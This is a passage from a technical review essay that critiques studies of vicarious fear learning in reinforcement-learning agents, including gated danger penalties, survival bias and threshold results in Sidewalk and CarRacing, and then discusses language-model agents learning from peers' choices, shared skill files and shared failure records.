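The same thing happens in imitation learning, where a network rewards an agent for behaving like an expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that agents whose learned rewards were mostly negative early in training often ended their episodes early instead of trying to imitate the expert. Rewards that are always positive encourage the agent to stay alive and go round in circles without finishing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two problems termination bias and survival bias. Survival bias may already have helped the observer designed by Venuto and colleagues, and it could also affect the positive half of the 2026 method.

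Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem without a gate, by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. In the example above, if every step after death counted as −1, dying at step 10 would bring a total penalty of about 95, and surviving would give the agent a higher return. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another method, which gives unsafe endings a large negative value and requires the driving agent to keep its average level of fear within a tolerable range, so occasional fear is acceptable. Both methods assign a low value to the ending itself, so an agent that learns only from its own experience has to reach that ending before the value can affect it. A gated penalty has the advantage of applying a few steps earlier.

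The gate reduces the living penalty but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent starts an episode facing the road, and the classifier flags every position near it at 0.7. Turning round and leaving takes four flagged steps, while walking into the road takes one, so the agent is penalized 2.8 for leaving and 0.7 for dying. It will learn to leave only if it expects enough reward elsewhere to make up the difference.

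The threshold is also hard to choose. With the same classifier, lowering it can only add penalties. Sanchez and colleagues compare an agent with a very low threshold to a person with an anxiety disorder, who sees danger in too many things. In 2026 they suggested requiring more confidence before penalising high-risk behaviour. For lethal hazards, requiring less confidence seems wiser, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed hazard. However, the living cost limits how low the threshold can go.

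### Comparison with a danger classifier

The finished system resembles a much older one from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, in which Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained a network, F, to estimate the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever their agent met a catastrophe, the program stored the states just before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and F was trained on equal numbers of each. Entering a state s′ then reduced the agent's reward by λF(s′), where λ sets the strength of the fear, and a catastrophe reduced it by the full λ.

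If the bad class has a value of −1 and α equals λ, the 2026 method's penalty is also the weight times the estimated probability of danger, except for the gate. Neither paper by Sanchez and colleagues cites this work.

Lipton and colleagues stored examples to solve a different problem. An agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes stops experiencing them, so its network gradually forgets them and the agent repeats the mistake. The stored examples prevent this, and a frozen memory should do the same for an agent trained with PPO.

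They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, a fear penalty reduces the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. The proof requires little more than a penalty of limited size, so it should also apply to negative vicarious conditioning. The result gives another reason for the gate, because without one even the best policy is penalized at every step, which makes ε effectively 1 and the guarantee almost useless.

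Lipton and colleagues found that a fear penalty worked better when it began at a safe distance from the danger. If the danger zone was too small, the penalty applied only in states where a catastrophe was already inevitable. Three-step demonstrations could have the same problem. Three steps may be enough for someone walking towards a road to stop, but a fast car could already be too close for braking to help.

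The important difference is that Lipton's agent had to experience the catastrophes itself, while Sanchez and colleagues supply the examples before the agent starts learning. If Lipton's fear network were trained on another robot's accidents, it would do much the same job.

The external memory is the other difference, but it is unclear how much it contributes. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), which introduced this kind of memory, multiplied the similarity by an adjustable number, the key strength, before calculating each row's share of the retrieved memory. The 2026 kernel has no such number. If one row matches the agent's experience perfectly and the other 127 are unrelated to it, the matching row's share is e / (e + 127), where e is about 2.72. That is about 2 per cent, so the retrieved memory is mostly a blend of irrelevant rows. With a key strength of 10, the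 share would be over 99 per cent.

The memory could still work without a key strength. The formula that Santoro and colleagues published also lacks one, yet their network was 82.8 per cent accurate the second time it was shown an unfamiliar handwritten character, choosing among five labels. But they reshuffled the labels between episodes, so the network could not learn in its weights which label belonged to which character and had to use its memory. In the method of Sanchez and colleagues, a bad outcome always has the same label, and the classifier receives the agent's embedding directly as well as the retrieved memory, so it could learn to recognise danger while ignoring the memory. Training the same classifier on the same demonstrations without a memory would test this, but Sanchez and colleagues report no such test.

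The memory also cannot learn a new hazard from a single demonstration. Santoro's network received the correct label for each character along with the next image, so it could store the character and its label together. The table in the 2026 method contains embeddings without their outcomes, so a new row would not show whether the experience was good or bad. If another robot found a new danger, somebody would have to add the recording to the training set and train the network again. The method needs only a few demonstrations, but it trains on each one many times.

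Removing a mistaken warning is just as difficult. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no extinction, so a stored fear persists even if the agent's own experience contradicts it. They expect extrinsic rewards to override the fear eventually, but those rewards can't correct a false alarm where harmless and deadly places both give a reward of 0.

Frozen models of recorded failures have since become much larger. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected 124,354 recordings of simulated robots handling objects, of which 85,969 were failures. They trained a reward model on a labelled part of the collection, using a language model that can also take in images. It then scored new attempts while PPO trained the robot's policy:

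r = (A_now − A_before) + d × S − p_type − d × p_outcome

A is the estimated progress on the task, S is the estimated chance that the attempt succeeded, and d is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before. The penalty p_type covers mistakes that the model detects, such as losing grip on an object, and p_outcome covers requirements still unmet at the end.

As in the 2026 method, a penalty applies only if the model is confident enough. Zhao and colleagues also limit the size of the penalties and control for duplicates, which should help keep them from becoming a penalty on every time step. The progress terms measure changes in progress, so a robot earns nothing by waiting. Across five tasks, the policies succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent when the reward covered only progress and success. This is good evidence that recorded failures can improve an agent's reward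 function. But most of these failures were mistakes such as dropping a pot, and the model needed 36 categories of mistake and thousands of labelled recordings to recognise them.

### Whose experience is it?

Learning is vicarious only if the outcome happened to somebody else, and the 2025 experiments barely met this condition. To make the 38 examples of danger, Sanchez and colleagues placed the simulated agent in a safe spot and steered it towards the fatal boundary within three actions. For the 38 safe examples, they placed it at random and had it take three actions in any other direction. No independent demonstrator came to harm while pursuing its own goals. The agent was learning mostly from its designers, who already knew where the danger was and used the agent's body to illustrate it.

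The observer's recordings are made from the demonstrator's point of view, in the same format as its own observations, so it never sees another agent. This avoids the correspondence problem, which the mice behind the clear wall did face. If a robot saw another robot fall from a distant ledge, the encoder would have no way to match that scene to the robot's own view from the edge.

Learning from a demonstrator with a different body takes more work. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) teaches a humanoid robot from a single video of a person failing at a task, so the person's movements have to be converted into ones the robot can make. The robot then uses the part of the attempt before the failure, and a model that interprets images and text infers what the person was trying to do. But the aim is to complete the task, so the robot gets no lasting warning about what went wrong.

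The observer also receives very little information about the outcome. For animals and children, the unconditioned stimulus is another's frightened reaction, but the software uses a class label. Training keeps only the sign of v, so values of −1 and −100 have the same effect on the network. The size matters only later, as a single number for the whole class. A demonstrator that scraped a wheel would therefore produce the same penalty as one that was destroyed, although the theory allows v to express the difference.

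Trust has even less effect. The coefficient k appears in the equation for the value of each observation but not in the pseudocode. Halving it would change nothing, because the value would keep its sign. To give k an effect, a designer could multiply the class value by it, which would turn the −0.7 in the earlier example into −0.35 for a demonstrator trusted at 0.5. But the memory does not record which demonstrator supplied which row, so k could not vary between demonstrators.

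Both papers set trust to 1, on the reasoning that young children accept what their parents show them. Sanchez and colleagues cite evidence that children learn fear from a parent and not from a stranger, but Skversky-Blocq and colleagues found mixed results on this point in the studies they reviewed. A closer relationship also doesn't always go with more learning. *Anxiety Sensitivity Moderates the Association Between Father-Child Relationship Security and Fear Transmission* reports an experiment in which 55 children aged 8 to 12 watched videos of a parent and a stranger receiving shocks after different cues. Among children with higher anxiety sensitivity, those with a less secure relationship with their father reacted more strongly to the parent's cue. Security is not quite the same as trust, but the finding suggests that one multiplier is too simple a model of how children weigh a warning.

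The same program would meet the working definition of vicarious conditioning, with no change to its design, if the recordings came from robots that had really had accidents. Learning this way would be closer to sharing memories than to watching others, but sharing memories may be easier for a fleet of robots with identical cameras.

Sanchez and colleagues defend their method mainly on the grounds that it requires little from the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning requires a record of the demonstrator's actions, which the agent is trained to copy. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer the demonstrator's reward function, and most methods that learn from observations alone aim to recover its policy, often from many recordings. Sanchez and colleagues' method requires only a few image sequences and a judgement on each. The agent learns about the demonstrator's experience and can find its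 own way to act on it. Because the recordings contain no actions, a demonstrator with different controls could supply them if its camera shows the hazard in much the same way.

This is a real advantage, but it is less unusual than they suggest. The observers designed by Price and Boutilier and by Venuto and colleagues needed neither actions nor the demonstrator's rewards. Burnwal and colleagues' cost model also works without reward or cost labels, although it needs recorded actions. Rewarding an agent for matching something stored is not new either. In 2023, Bengio, Richards and their co-authors presented an algorithm that learns prototypes of the critical steps in a task and gives an intrinsic reward when the current state matches one.

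Whether the method needs a reward function also depends on what counts as one. The 2025 paper defines the value of a demonstration as the sum of the values the demonstrator gives to the three states, weighted by how likely it is to reach them. An observer cannot calculate this without the demonstrator's value function, so the program uses a fixed number instead. Somebody still has to label the outcome as bad, which is the most important information the demonstrator's reward function would have provided. They also have to choose the size of the penalty and its weight against the task.

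## What stored demonstrations achieved in simulation

Sanchez and colleagues tested their 2026 method in two simulated worlds where a fatal mistake ends the episode without a penalty. They trained each version of the agent in five runs of 1,000 episodes and scored it on the last 200. The memory network had learned from 26 demonstrations of each class.

### Survival in Sidewalk

An agent in Sidewalk sees through a camera and can turn left, turn right or move forward. According to the simulator's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Sidewalk*, the agent earns a reward only when it reaches an object on the pavement. The episode ends if the agent enters the street or reaches the 150-step limit.

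Agents trained with plain PPO survived for 116.9 steps on average, compared with 44.3 for agents trained with the group's earlier, ungated method. The table shows the results for the new method at three inhibition thresholds, with the standard deviation across the five runs. Some agents trained on the intrinsic penalty alone, and others on the penalty plus the extrinsic reward.

| Threshold | Steps survived, penalty alone | Steps survived, penalty plus extrinsic reward |
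|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 130.6 ± 13.5 | 126.4 ± 14.9 |
| 0.60 | 140.0 ± 11.2 | 142.2 ± 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 100.2 ± 50.3 | 133.8 ± 12.5 |

The best version survived 25 steps longer than plain PPO, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But the average extrinsic reward was close to zero for every agent, so the agents that survived longer had not learned the task. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledged this in 2026. In 2025 they had described their agent as able to solve such environments, although its average extrinsic reward never exceeded 0.001.

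Because the extrinsic reward was almost always zero, the two columns are practically the same experiment run twice. The difference between the two results for the highest threshold, 100.2 and 133.8, therefore shows how much the average of five runs can vary by chance. The agent failed badly in one or two of the five runs at this threshold. Combining the columns gives averages of 128.5, 141.1 and 117.0 steps for the lowest, middle and highest thresholds. The middle threshold was also the best in the 2025 experiment, so it probably works better than the others. The highest did no better overall than plain PPO.

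The earlier method's poor result fits the living-cost explanation. However, the new method differs from the earlier one in having a gate and in storing sequences instead of single images. Running the new network without its gate would show how much the gate contributes.

Survival is also a weak measure of caution here because it can't distinguish an agent that avoids the street on its way somewhere from one that goes nowhere. An agent that turned on the spot for the whole episode would survive all 150 steps and beat every agent in the table. One that walked straight to the object in 60 steps would have a shorter episode than plain PPO.

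### Deaths during training

Sanchez and colleagues do not report how often their agents died, but the averages imply a minimum. Over its last 200 episodes, the best agent in 2026 fell an average of 7.8 steps short of the limit. It hardly ever reached the goal, so deaths caused nearly all of that shortfall. One death can shorten an episode by at most 149 steps, so the agent must have died about ten times or more. If deaths came halfway through an episode on average, it would have died about 21 times, compared with 88 for plain PPO.

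The 2025 experiment's averages cover all 1,000 training episodes, so they set a minimum for the number of deaths per run. The agent with the middle threshold survived for 135.4 steps on average, which implies at least 97 deaths. Plain PPO survived for 115.1 steps on average, which implies at least 234.

The demonstrations therefore probably prevented many deaths, but far from all of them. Sanchez and colleagues present both papers as steps towards agents that have only one life. An agent that sees recordings of the danger before its first episode and still dies 97 times while learning is a long way from that goal.

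### What the threshold did

Under the published reward equation, lowering the threshold can only add penalties. Sanchez and colleagues agreed in 2025, writing that a low threshold punishes anything resembling the demonstrations and a high one punishes only close matches. But in 2026 they wrote that a threshold of 0.25 gave a weak result because the classifier "activates too infrequently", and that at 0.95 the penalty applied to nearly every observation early in training.

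The recorded penalties do follow this pattern. At a threshold of 0.95, agents that trained on the penalty alone started with total penalties of about 60 to 95 per episode, while those with lower thresholds stayed near zero. If the agents shared one classifier and began with similar behaviour, the equation makes this impossible, because any experience that incurred a penalty at 0.95 would have incurred the same penalty at 0.25.

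Each run may have had its own memory network, and a few of these networks may have classified almost everything as dangerous, which would also explain why only one or two runs failed. Alternatively, the program may differ from the equation. If it penalised the agent unless the classifier was sufficiently confident that the behaviour was *safe*, a threshold of 0.95 would penalise nearly everything and one of 0.25 very little. But the published pseudocode does the reverse, and this explanation also conflicts with a later passage in the 2026 paper, which treats a low threshold for bad demonstrations as the strict setting. Applying several thresholds to the same classifier and the same recorded episodes would settle the question.

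Sanchez and colleagues (2025) had expected the low threshold to produce the longest episodes, but the middle threshold did, averaging 135.4 steps against 128.7 for the low one. They suggested that the low-threshold agent's episodes were shorter because it found the goal more consistently. By their description of the reward, an agent that reaches the goal with half its steps left earns 0.5, so the average reward is also the average fraction of an episode cut short by success. An average reward of 0.001 therefore means that success shortened episodes by an average of 0.15 of a step, too little to explain a difference of 6.7 steps.

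Until somebody resolves this, the results support setting the gate's threshold somewhere in the middle, but a designer can't tell from them whether to raise or lower it to make an agent more cautious.

### Staying on the road in CarRacing

The second world, CarRacing, shows a car from above on a track that changes every episode. Under the normal rules in Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, the car starts at rest in the centre of the road. It loses 0.1 points per frame and earns points for each new tile of track it visits, up to 1,000 for the whole track. Completing the track in 732 frames scores 926.8 points.

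Sanchez and colleagues narrowed the agent's view and limited episodes to 350 steps. If the car touched the grass, the episode ended without a penalty. The positive demonstrations showed a car in the centre of its lane, and the negative ones showed a car turning towards the grass. The table gives the range of averages across thresholds of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90.

| Agent | Steps survived | Extrinsic reward | Intrinsic reward |
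|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 33.3 | 4.66 | 0 |
| Ungated fear penalty | 24.4 | 2.93 | −6.5 |
| Positive demonstrations | 81.3 to 88.5 | 1.36 to 2.05 | 38.9 to 46.5 |
| Negative demonstrations | 18.4 to 24.8 | 1.92 to 2.83 | −5.6 to −3.2 |
| Both | 57.5 to 78.7 | 1.09 to 1.82 | 21.2 to 46.4 |

With positive demonstrations and a threshold of 0.90, the agent survived for 88.5 steps, nearly three times as long as the plain PPO agent, but its extrinsic reward was lower, at 1.36 compared with 4.66. Sanchez and colleagues explain that the plain PPO agent drives aggressively, visiting tiles quickly and soon hitting the grass, while the agent with demonstrations follows the centre of the lane as they taught it to.

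How much progress the cautious agent gave up depends on whether the penalty of 0.1 per frame still applied. Sanchez and colleagues mention the penalty when discussing their results, which suggests that it did. Adding it back gives about 8.0 points from tiles for plain PPO and 10.2 for the cautious agent, or 0.8 and 1.0 per cent of a lap. In that case the cautious agent went slightly further and scored lower only because it spent more time on the road. If the penalty didn't apply, the cautious agent covered less than a third as much track as plain PPO. Either way, unless the researchers also changed the value of a tile, neither agent completed much more than 1 per cent of a lap on average. These results are about surviving the first moments of a drive, and the "conservative driving" may have consisted largely of going slowly.

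The longer survival could also be due to survival bias, since the positive agent received about 0.5 points of intrinsic reward per step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* describes a control that would test this, in which some agents received the same reward at every step and no information from any demonstration. With a constant reward of about 0.69, agents never completed any of the five tasks. With a constant penalty of the same size, they always completed the simplest task and reached the goal in a room with lava 65 per cent of the time. A constant reward can therefore change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but Sanchez and colleagues did not test one in CarRacing.

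The results from negative demonstrations are harder to reconcile with the idea that the agent learned from what it was shown. Agents warned about turning towards the grass, which ended the episode, died sooner than agents that weren't warned. Sanchez and colleagues say that avoidance is unsuited to a task where the car must stay on the track, and that the agent's failure shows that the method responds correctly to good and bad examples. But a driver that avoided turning towards the grass would stay on the track. A per-step penalty seems a better explanation. At a threshold of 0.60, the agent lost about 0.3 points per step and survived for 18.4 steps, while at 0.20 it survived for almost exactly as long as the ungated agent.

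In CarRacing, the sign of the intrinsic reward is enough to predict whether the agent lives longer or dies sooner. Sidewalk is better evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters, because agents lived longer there even though their intrinsic reward was negative, and a constant penalty would have encouraged them to die early. A further test would be to shuffle the good and bad labels when training the memory network and see whether the benefit disappeared.

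At every threshold, agents given both kinds of demonstration survived for less time on average than those given only positive ones, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference. Sanchez and colleagues suggest that the conflicting signals made learning unstable.

### Which reward wins

Sanchez and colleagues write that if the two rewards conflict, "the extrinsic reward eventually dominates". The Sidewalk experiment could not test this because there was almost no extrinsic reward. In CarRacing, the agent that survived longest collected 46.5 points of intrinsic reward from the demonstrations and 1.4 points of extrinsic reward from the task.

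The method doesn't shift the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward over time, because the memory network and the weight on its output are both fixed. The extrinsic reward can outweigh the intrinsic reward only if the agent learns to drive in a way that earns much more of it. This is possible in principle, since a whole lap is worth 1,000 extrinsic points, while a full episode would yield no more than 350 intrinsic points if that reward were at most 1 point per step. A car that drove quickly along the centre of the lane could collect plenty of both. No agent was close to driving this way after 1,000 episodes, so "eventually" would have to mean much longer training.

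Sanchez and colleagues also compare this agent's total of 47.9 with plain PPO's 4.7, and present the higher total as a success on the full objective. The comparison is uninformative because plain PPO could not earn the intrinsic part of the total.

### Fear that cannot fade

The method has no extinction, as Sanchez and colleagues concede, so if a harmless corner of the pavement resembles a stored accident, the agent receives the same penalty on its hundredth safe visit as on its first. PPO can learn to pass through the corner despite the penalty if there is a large enough reward beyond it, but it cannot learn that the corner is harmless. Neither experiment included a deliberately mistaken demonstration, so nobody knows how much damage one would do.

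A designer could add extinction by reducing the penalty by 10 per cent each time the agent ignored a warning and came to no harm. After 22 safe visits, the penalty would be below a tenth of its original size. But if one visit in a hundred were fatal, an agent would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving all 22, and would then have little penalty left to keep it away from a real hazard. The penalty would need to fade much more slowly where the possible harm is fatal.

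It would also need to be specific. The current method has one penalty for all bad outcomes, so safe visits to the harmless corner would also weaken the fear of the street. To avoid this, the memory would have to keep a separate value for each demonstration and a record of how often experience had contradicted it.

### Other agents in Sidewalk

Two other groups have trained agents in Sidewalk using recordings, and both reported whether their agents learned the task. Venuto and colleagues (2019) used their avoidance method. Malato and Hautamäki (2025), in *Search-Based Adversarial Estimates for Improving Sample Efficiency in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of a person playing well. Their learner looks up similar moments in the recordings to adjust its estimates of what each action is worth.

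| Study | Recordings | Runs | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venuto and colleagues | A demonstrator trained to enter or follow the street | 20 | Success rate |
| Malato and Hautamäki | About five minutes of human play | 5 | Extrinsic reward |
| Sanchez and colleagues, 2025 | 38 dangerous and 38 safe sequences | 5 | Steps survived, all 1,000 episodes |
| Sanchez and colleagues, 2026 | 26 sequences per class | 5 | Steps survived, last 200 episodes |

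A run of 1,000 episodes in Sidewalk contains at most 150,000 steps, whereas Malato and Hautamäki trained for 2.5 million. Their comparison learner, which had no demonstrations, earned an average reward of 0.025 after 500,000 steps, 0.301 after a million and 0.673 after 2.5 million. The sample PPO command in *MiniWorld (gym-miniworld)*, the documentation for the family of simulators that includes Sidewalk, specifies 5 million frames. An extrinsic reward near zero after 150,000 steps is therefore unsurprising, and it is not evidence that vicarious conditioning would fail to help an agent reach the goal in a longer run.

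The same figures count against a 2025 claim by Sanchez and colleagues that PPO alone cannot solve Sidewalk because the fatal ending gives it no information. Malato and Hautamäki's comparison learner got no information from that ending either, and it still learned the task by finding the goal often enough. It used a different algorithm, but Venuto and colleagues used plain PPO, which failed from only some of their random seeds. An ending that gives no information makes the task slow and dangerous to learn, but not impossible for an agent that can restart after every death.

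Sanchez and colleagues also list a reward of 0.769, which comes from Malato and Hautamäki's learner. That learner had only the five minutes of human play and no predefined optimal policy. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the figure to methods with such a policy and call it a theoretical upper bound, but it is better understood as an example of what good demonstrations can contribute. The learner reached an average reward of 0.6 after about 1.2 million steps, while the same algorithm without demonstrations needed 1.8 million.

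Venuto and colleagues and Sanchez and colleagues both taught an agent to avoid a demonstrator that went into the street. Venuto and colleagues' agent had a much higher success rate than plain PPO, while Sanchez and colleagues' agents hardly ever succeeded, but this doesn't show that the older method is better. Venuto and colleagues' agent had a whole trained demonstrator to learn from, and its bonus may have helped partly by rewarding survival. The reward for success also differed, because their version of Sidewalk deducted up to 0.9 for slowness and the current one deducts up to 0.2.

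Venuto and colleagues add that their agent kept off the road during training, but they don't say how often it died. A fair comparison would train both methods for the same few million steps and count successes and deaths from the start of training.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or a replication of either experiment by Sanchez and colleagues. Anyone who tried would have to guess the settings missing from the 2026 paper, and the 2025 paper gives the interval between policy updates as 450 steps in one place and 350 in another.

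## Language-model agents that use other agents' experience

An agent built on a large language model only needs to read about a new danger to recognise it, whereas the memory network of Sanchez and colleagues must train again first. After one agent fails at a task, a person or a program writes a record of the failure, and another agent reads that record in its prompt before it acts, without any change to its own network.

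This is closer to instruction than to conditioning. Conditioning changes the observer itself, but here the lesson affects the agent only while the text is in its prompt. The agent also gets a conclusion that someone else drew from an accident, rather than seeing the accident, like a child whose parent says that the stove burns. It can accept or reject that conclusion.

A written record can name the cause of an accident and the conditions in which it happened, which an observer has to infer. Anyone who finds that a written warning is false can also delete it. But the reader depends on the writer to include the right details. If a robot slips on a wet ledge and somebody records only that ledges are dangerous, the reader can't tell that the water was to blame.

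Some agents see only their peers' actions and the rewards those actions earned, so they have to draw their own conclusions. This is closer to learning by watching than receiving a ready-made lesson is.

### Watching peers on a token budget

Kunal Jha, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Natasha Jaques gave language models this kind of information in the experiments for *From Solo to Social Learning* (September 2026). Ten agents played a bandit problem with 25 options, or arms, for 100 rounds, each for its own reward. Every arm had a fixed average payoff, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and each pull returned that average plus noise.

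In each round, an agent could look up which arm one peer had pulled in the previous round and what that peer had earned, before pulling an arm itself. The design follows the Rendell tournament, except that observing uses up tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) instead of a turn. An agent could generate 4,096 tokens per round for all its reasoning and actions. Unused tokens did not carry over, and an agent that ran out before pulling an arm earned nothing.

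To check that watching could help at all, the researchers first tested a hand-designed algorithm with no language model. The solo version adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, larger for arms it has seldom tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The social version first uses a similar rule to decide whom to learn from. Each source j, which is either a peer or the agent itself, gets a score:

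I(j) = (S + m) / (N + 1) + √(2 log T / (N + 1))

S is the total payoff the agent has seen from that source, N is the number of times it has consulted it, and m is a starting guess. T is the agent's total number of consultations across all sources, plus 10.

Suppose T is 40 and m is 1. A peer that the agent has consulted four times, with payoffs totalling 8, scores 1.8 + 1.21 = 3.01. A peer it has consulted once, with a payoff of 3, scores 2.0 + 1.92 = 3.92, and one it has never consulted scores 1.0 + 2.72 = 3.72. The agent therefore consults the second peer, and it will soon consult the third.

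Over 100 rounds, agents using the social version earned 25.7 more than those using the solo version, mainly because they found good arms sooner. The best of 25 arms pays about 3.8 per round on average, so the gain is roughly 7 per cent of what an agent would earn if it knew the best arm from the start. The gain was modest but consistent across 100 simulated environments.

The language models did not manage it. The table shows how their results changed when they could watch peers. The last column compares the two populations' reward per round, with the standard error, once both had used the same number of tokens.

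| Model | Reward per token | Total reward | Reward per round at equal token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −30% | +1.5% | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −42% | +4.0% | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −52% | −20.7% | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

No model earned significantly more reward for the same number of tokens. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much as they did alone but used more tokens. Only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence of harm comes from one model.

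Copying usually helped the GPT-OSS agent that did it. In 93.2 per cent of the cases where Jha and colleagues could make the comparison, the copied arm that an agent pulled was better than the best arm it had found itself. This comparison may favour copying, since an agent that copies early has found few arms of its own.

Watching peers hurt the group because GPT-OSS agents quickly settled on the arms they saw others pulling and stopped trying the rest, which left fewer agents to find a better arm. Rogers made the same argument about copiers in animal populations. Qwen agents that could watch also sometimes used up their token budget reasoning about whether to observe, and whom, before they could act. They completed a pull in 81.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 98.1 per cent for agents on their own.

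Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half the tokens for the pull raised Qwen's completion rate by 19.5 percentage points. GPT-OSS agents searched more widely when, in a random 15 per cent of turns, they were blocked from observing and had to try a new arm instead. With either change, agents that could watch others still did not reliably do better than solo agents under the same rules. Forced exploration raised Ministral's earnings by about 1.0 per round when it played alone, but by only 0.3 when it played with others. The models therefore also seem to have difficulty weighing what they see against what they have found out themselves.

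Narrower search doesn't always reduce reward, at least within 100 rounds. In a variant with practically unlimited arms, watching other agents also reduced the number of arms each population discovered, but GPT-OSS earned about 0.8 more per round when it could watch. This gain is uncertain because its standard error was 0.47.

Like the Rendell tournament, these experiments did not test hazards. Every arm had a positive average payoff, so a bad choice led to little more than a poor round. If some untried arms were lethal, the habit that hurt GPT-OSS might even save an agent, because the agent would stay with arms that its peers had survived.

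### Copying written procedures

In a second set of experiments, agents could share skill files, which are written procedures that an agent reads when it solves a task. The tasks came from IFBench, a benchmark where each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Jha and colleagues used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, in groups of five agents, with six groups per condition. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, test one on 100 training examples, copy the skill a peer had just used, along with its score, or do nothing. It then chose a skill and used it on a task. The researchers measured accuracy on 200 examples that the agents had not trained on.

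At equal token use, groups that could copy outscored solo agents by 0.14 percentage points with GPT-OSS and 0.98 points with GLM, but neither difference is significant. GLM agents improved sooner in groups, averaging 1.3 points higher over the course of learning, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS used about a third fewer tokens when it could copy, partly because the rules required a run through the 100 examples for every revision but not for copying.

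GLM agents that had to spread four observations over the whole run finished 2.4 points above those that had to make all four in the first ten rounds. Early on, many peers were still using the file that everyone had started with, so there was less worth copying.

Copying also made the skills within a group more alike. When GPT-OSS agents worked alone, their five final skills came from nearly five separate first revisions on average, but when they could copy, all five came from one. Agents often revised what they had copied, so the files were not identical, but a mistake in that first revision could have reached the whole group. A false warning that spread this way would be a collective hot stove effect.

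The main weakness seems to be letting the models decide when to copy. When a simple algorithm made those decisions, agents used 76 to 78 per cent fewer learning tokens than a fully automated solo system and finished within about one point of its accuracy. Choosing peers at random worked about as well as choosing them by their past scores, perhaps because copying had left the peers with nearly identical scores.

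### Shared records of failure

These agents mostly shared their successes, but warning others about a hazard requires a record of failures. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) built a shared store of failures for agents that do research by writing and running programs. After a failed attempt, a separate curator agent reads the code, its output and any notes, then records what the first agent tried, what happened, why the attempt failed and what to try instead.

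The curator must also classify the failure using fixed lists. For example, the scope can be local, limited to certain conditions, or general, and the recommended action can be to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. The next agent must then adopt or reject each record and give a reason. These rules make both agents consider how far the failure applies elsewhere, which an animal watching an accident may never do.

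Wang tested the records on 38 programming tasks from published research. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the other agent whose failures supplied the lessons was only a separate run of the same model.

| What the agent received | Tasks passed, out of 38 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, first attempt | 12 | – |
| Nothing, second attempt by a fresh agent | 12 | – |
| A record of one failure | 14 | 296 |
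| Raw code and error output, over three attempts | 17 | 1,109 |
| A record of three failures | 18 | 795 |

Agents given a record of one failure completed two more tasks than agents that just tried again. Agents given a record of three failures completed one more task than agents given the raw output, but those with the record had a fourth attempt. With so few tasks, both differences could easily be due to chance. The records were shorter than the raw output, but the curator needs tokens to write them. In total, a typical task used about 101,000 tokens with a record of three failures and 56,000 with raw output.

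One task shows how a good record can help. An agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's, and its three attempts with a neural network ran out of time. After each failure, it saw the error output and tried a different version of the same network. The curator treated the three attempts as one failed approach and suggested linear regression, which passed.

Wang found a larger effect when agents worked on a pair of equations that describe how a current and a wave affect each other. Agents first tested numerical methods on these equations and some simpler ones, producing 43 records of failure and 15 of success. Other agents then tried to solve three new problems with the same pair of equations. They solved none without records, one with the records of success, and all three with the records of failure.

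Three problems are too few to show that failures teach more than successes. There were also nearly three times as many failure records as success records, and the failure records contained more than warnings. In one problem, the agent took the exact amount of damping to use from a failure record, noting that this amount had already worked for the same starting conditions, so it was partly copying a success.

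The records also helped with a different pair of equations, where agents solved two of four problems with them and none without them. On one of the two unsolved problems, the records led the agent to a method unsuited to the new equations. This did not lower the score, because the agent without records also failed that problem, but it shows that a lesson can mislead an agent whose problem only looks similar.

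Other systems share failures while the agents are still working. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs up to eight web-search agents in parallel. When one reaches a dead end, such as a page it can't open, the system stores the type of failure, some advice and how many times the failure has happened. The other agents see the entries relevant to them, and each recurrence strengthens the advice not to retry. The full system outperformed competing systems, but Zhang and colleagues report no test without the failure list, so the list's contribution is unknown. The list could also preserve false alarms. If a page is offline for a minute, agents that follow the advice will not find out that it has come back.

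Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, gave a new agent lessons written by another agent, including rules drawn from failures. The new agent got top scores on six kinds of task, but the lessons came from the same six kinds. The tasks also required a written analysis, so the agent never experienced the results of its advice. In a further test on two tasks, the average score was 3.3 without the failure rules and 3.0 without the background knowledge, which suggests that the rules helped but were not the most important part of the lessons.

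### How a failure becomes a bad lesson

Before anyone can share a lesson from a failure, someone has to work out what the failure means. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined this step. The agents in the study learned from their own past failures and not from each other's, but the writer of a lesson can make the same mistakes no matter who reads it.

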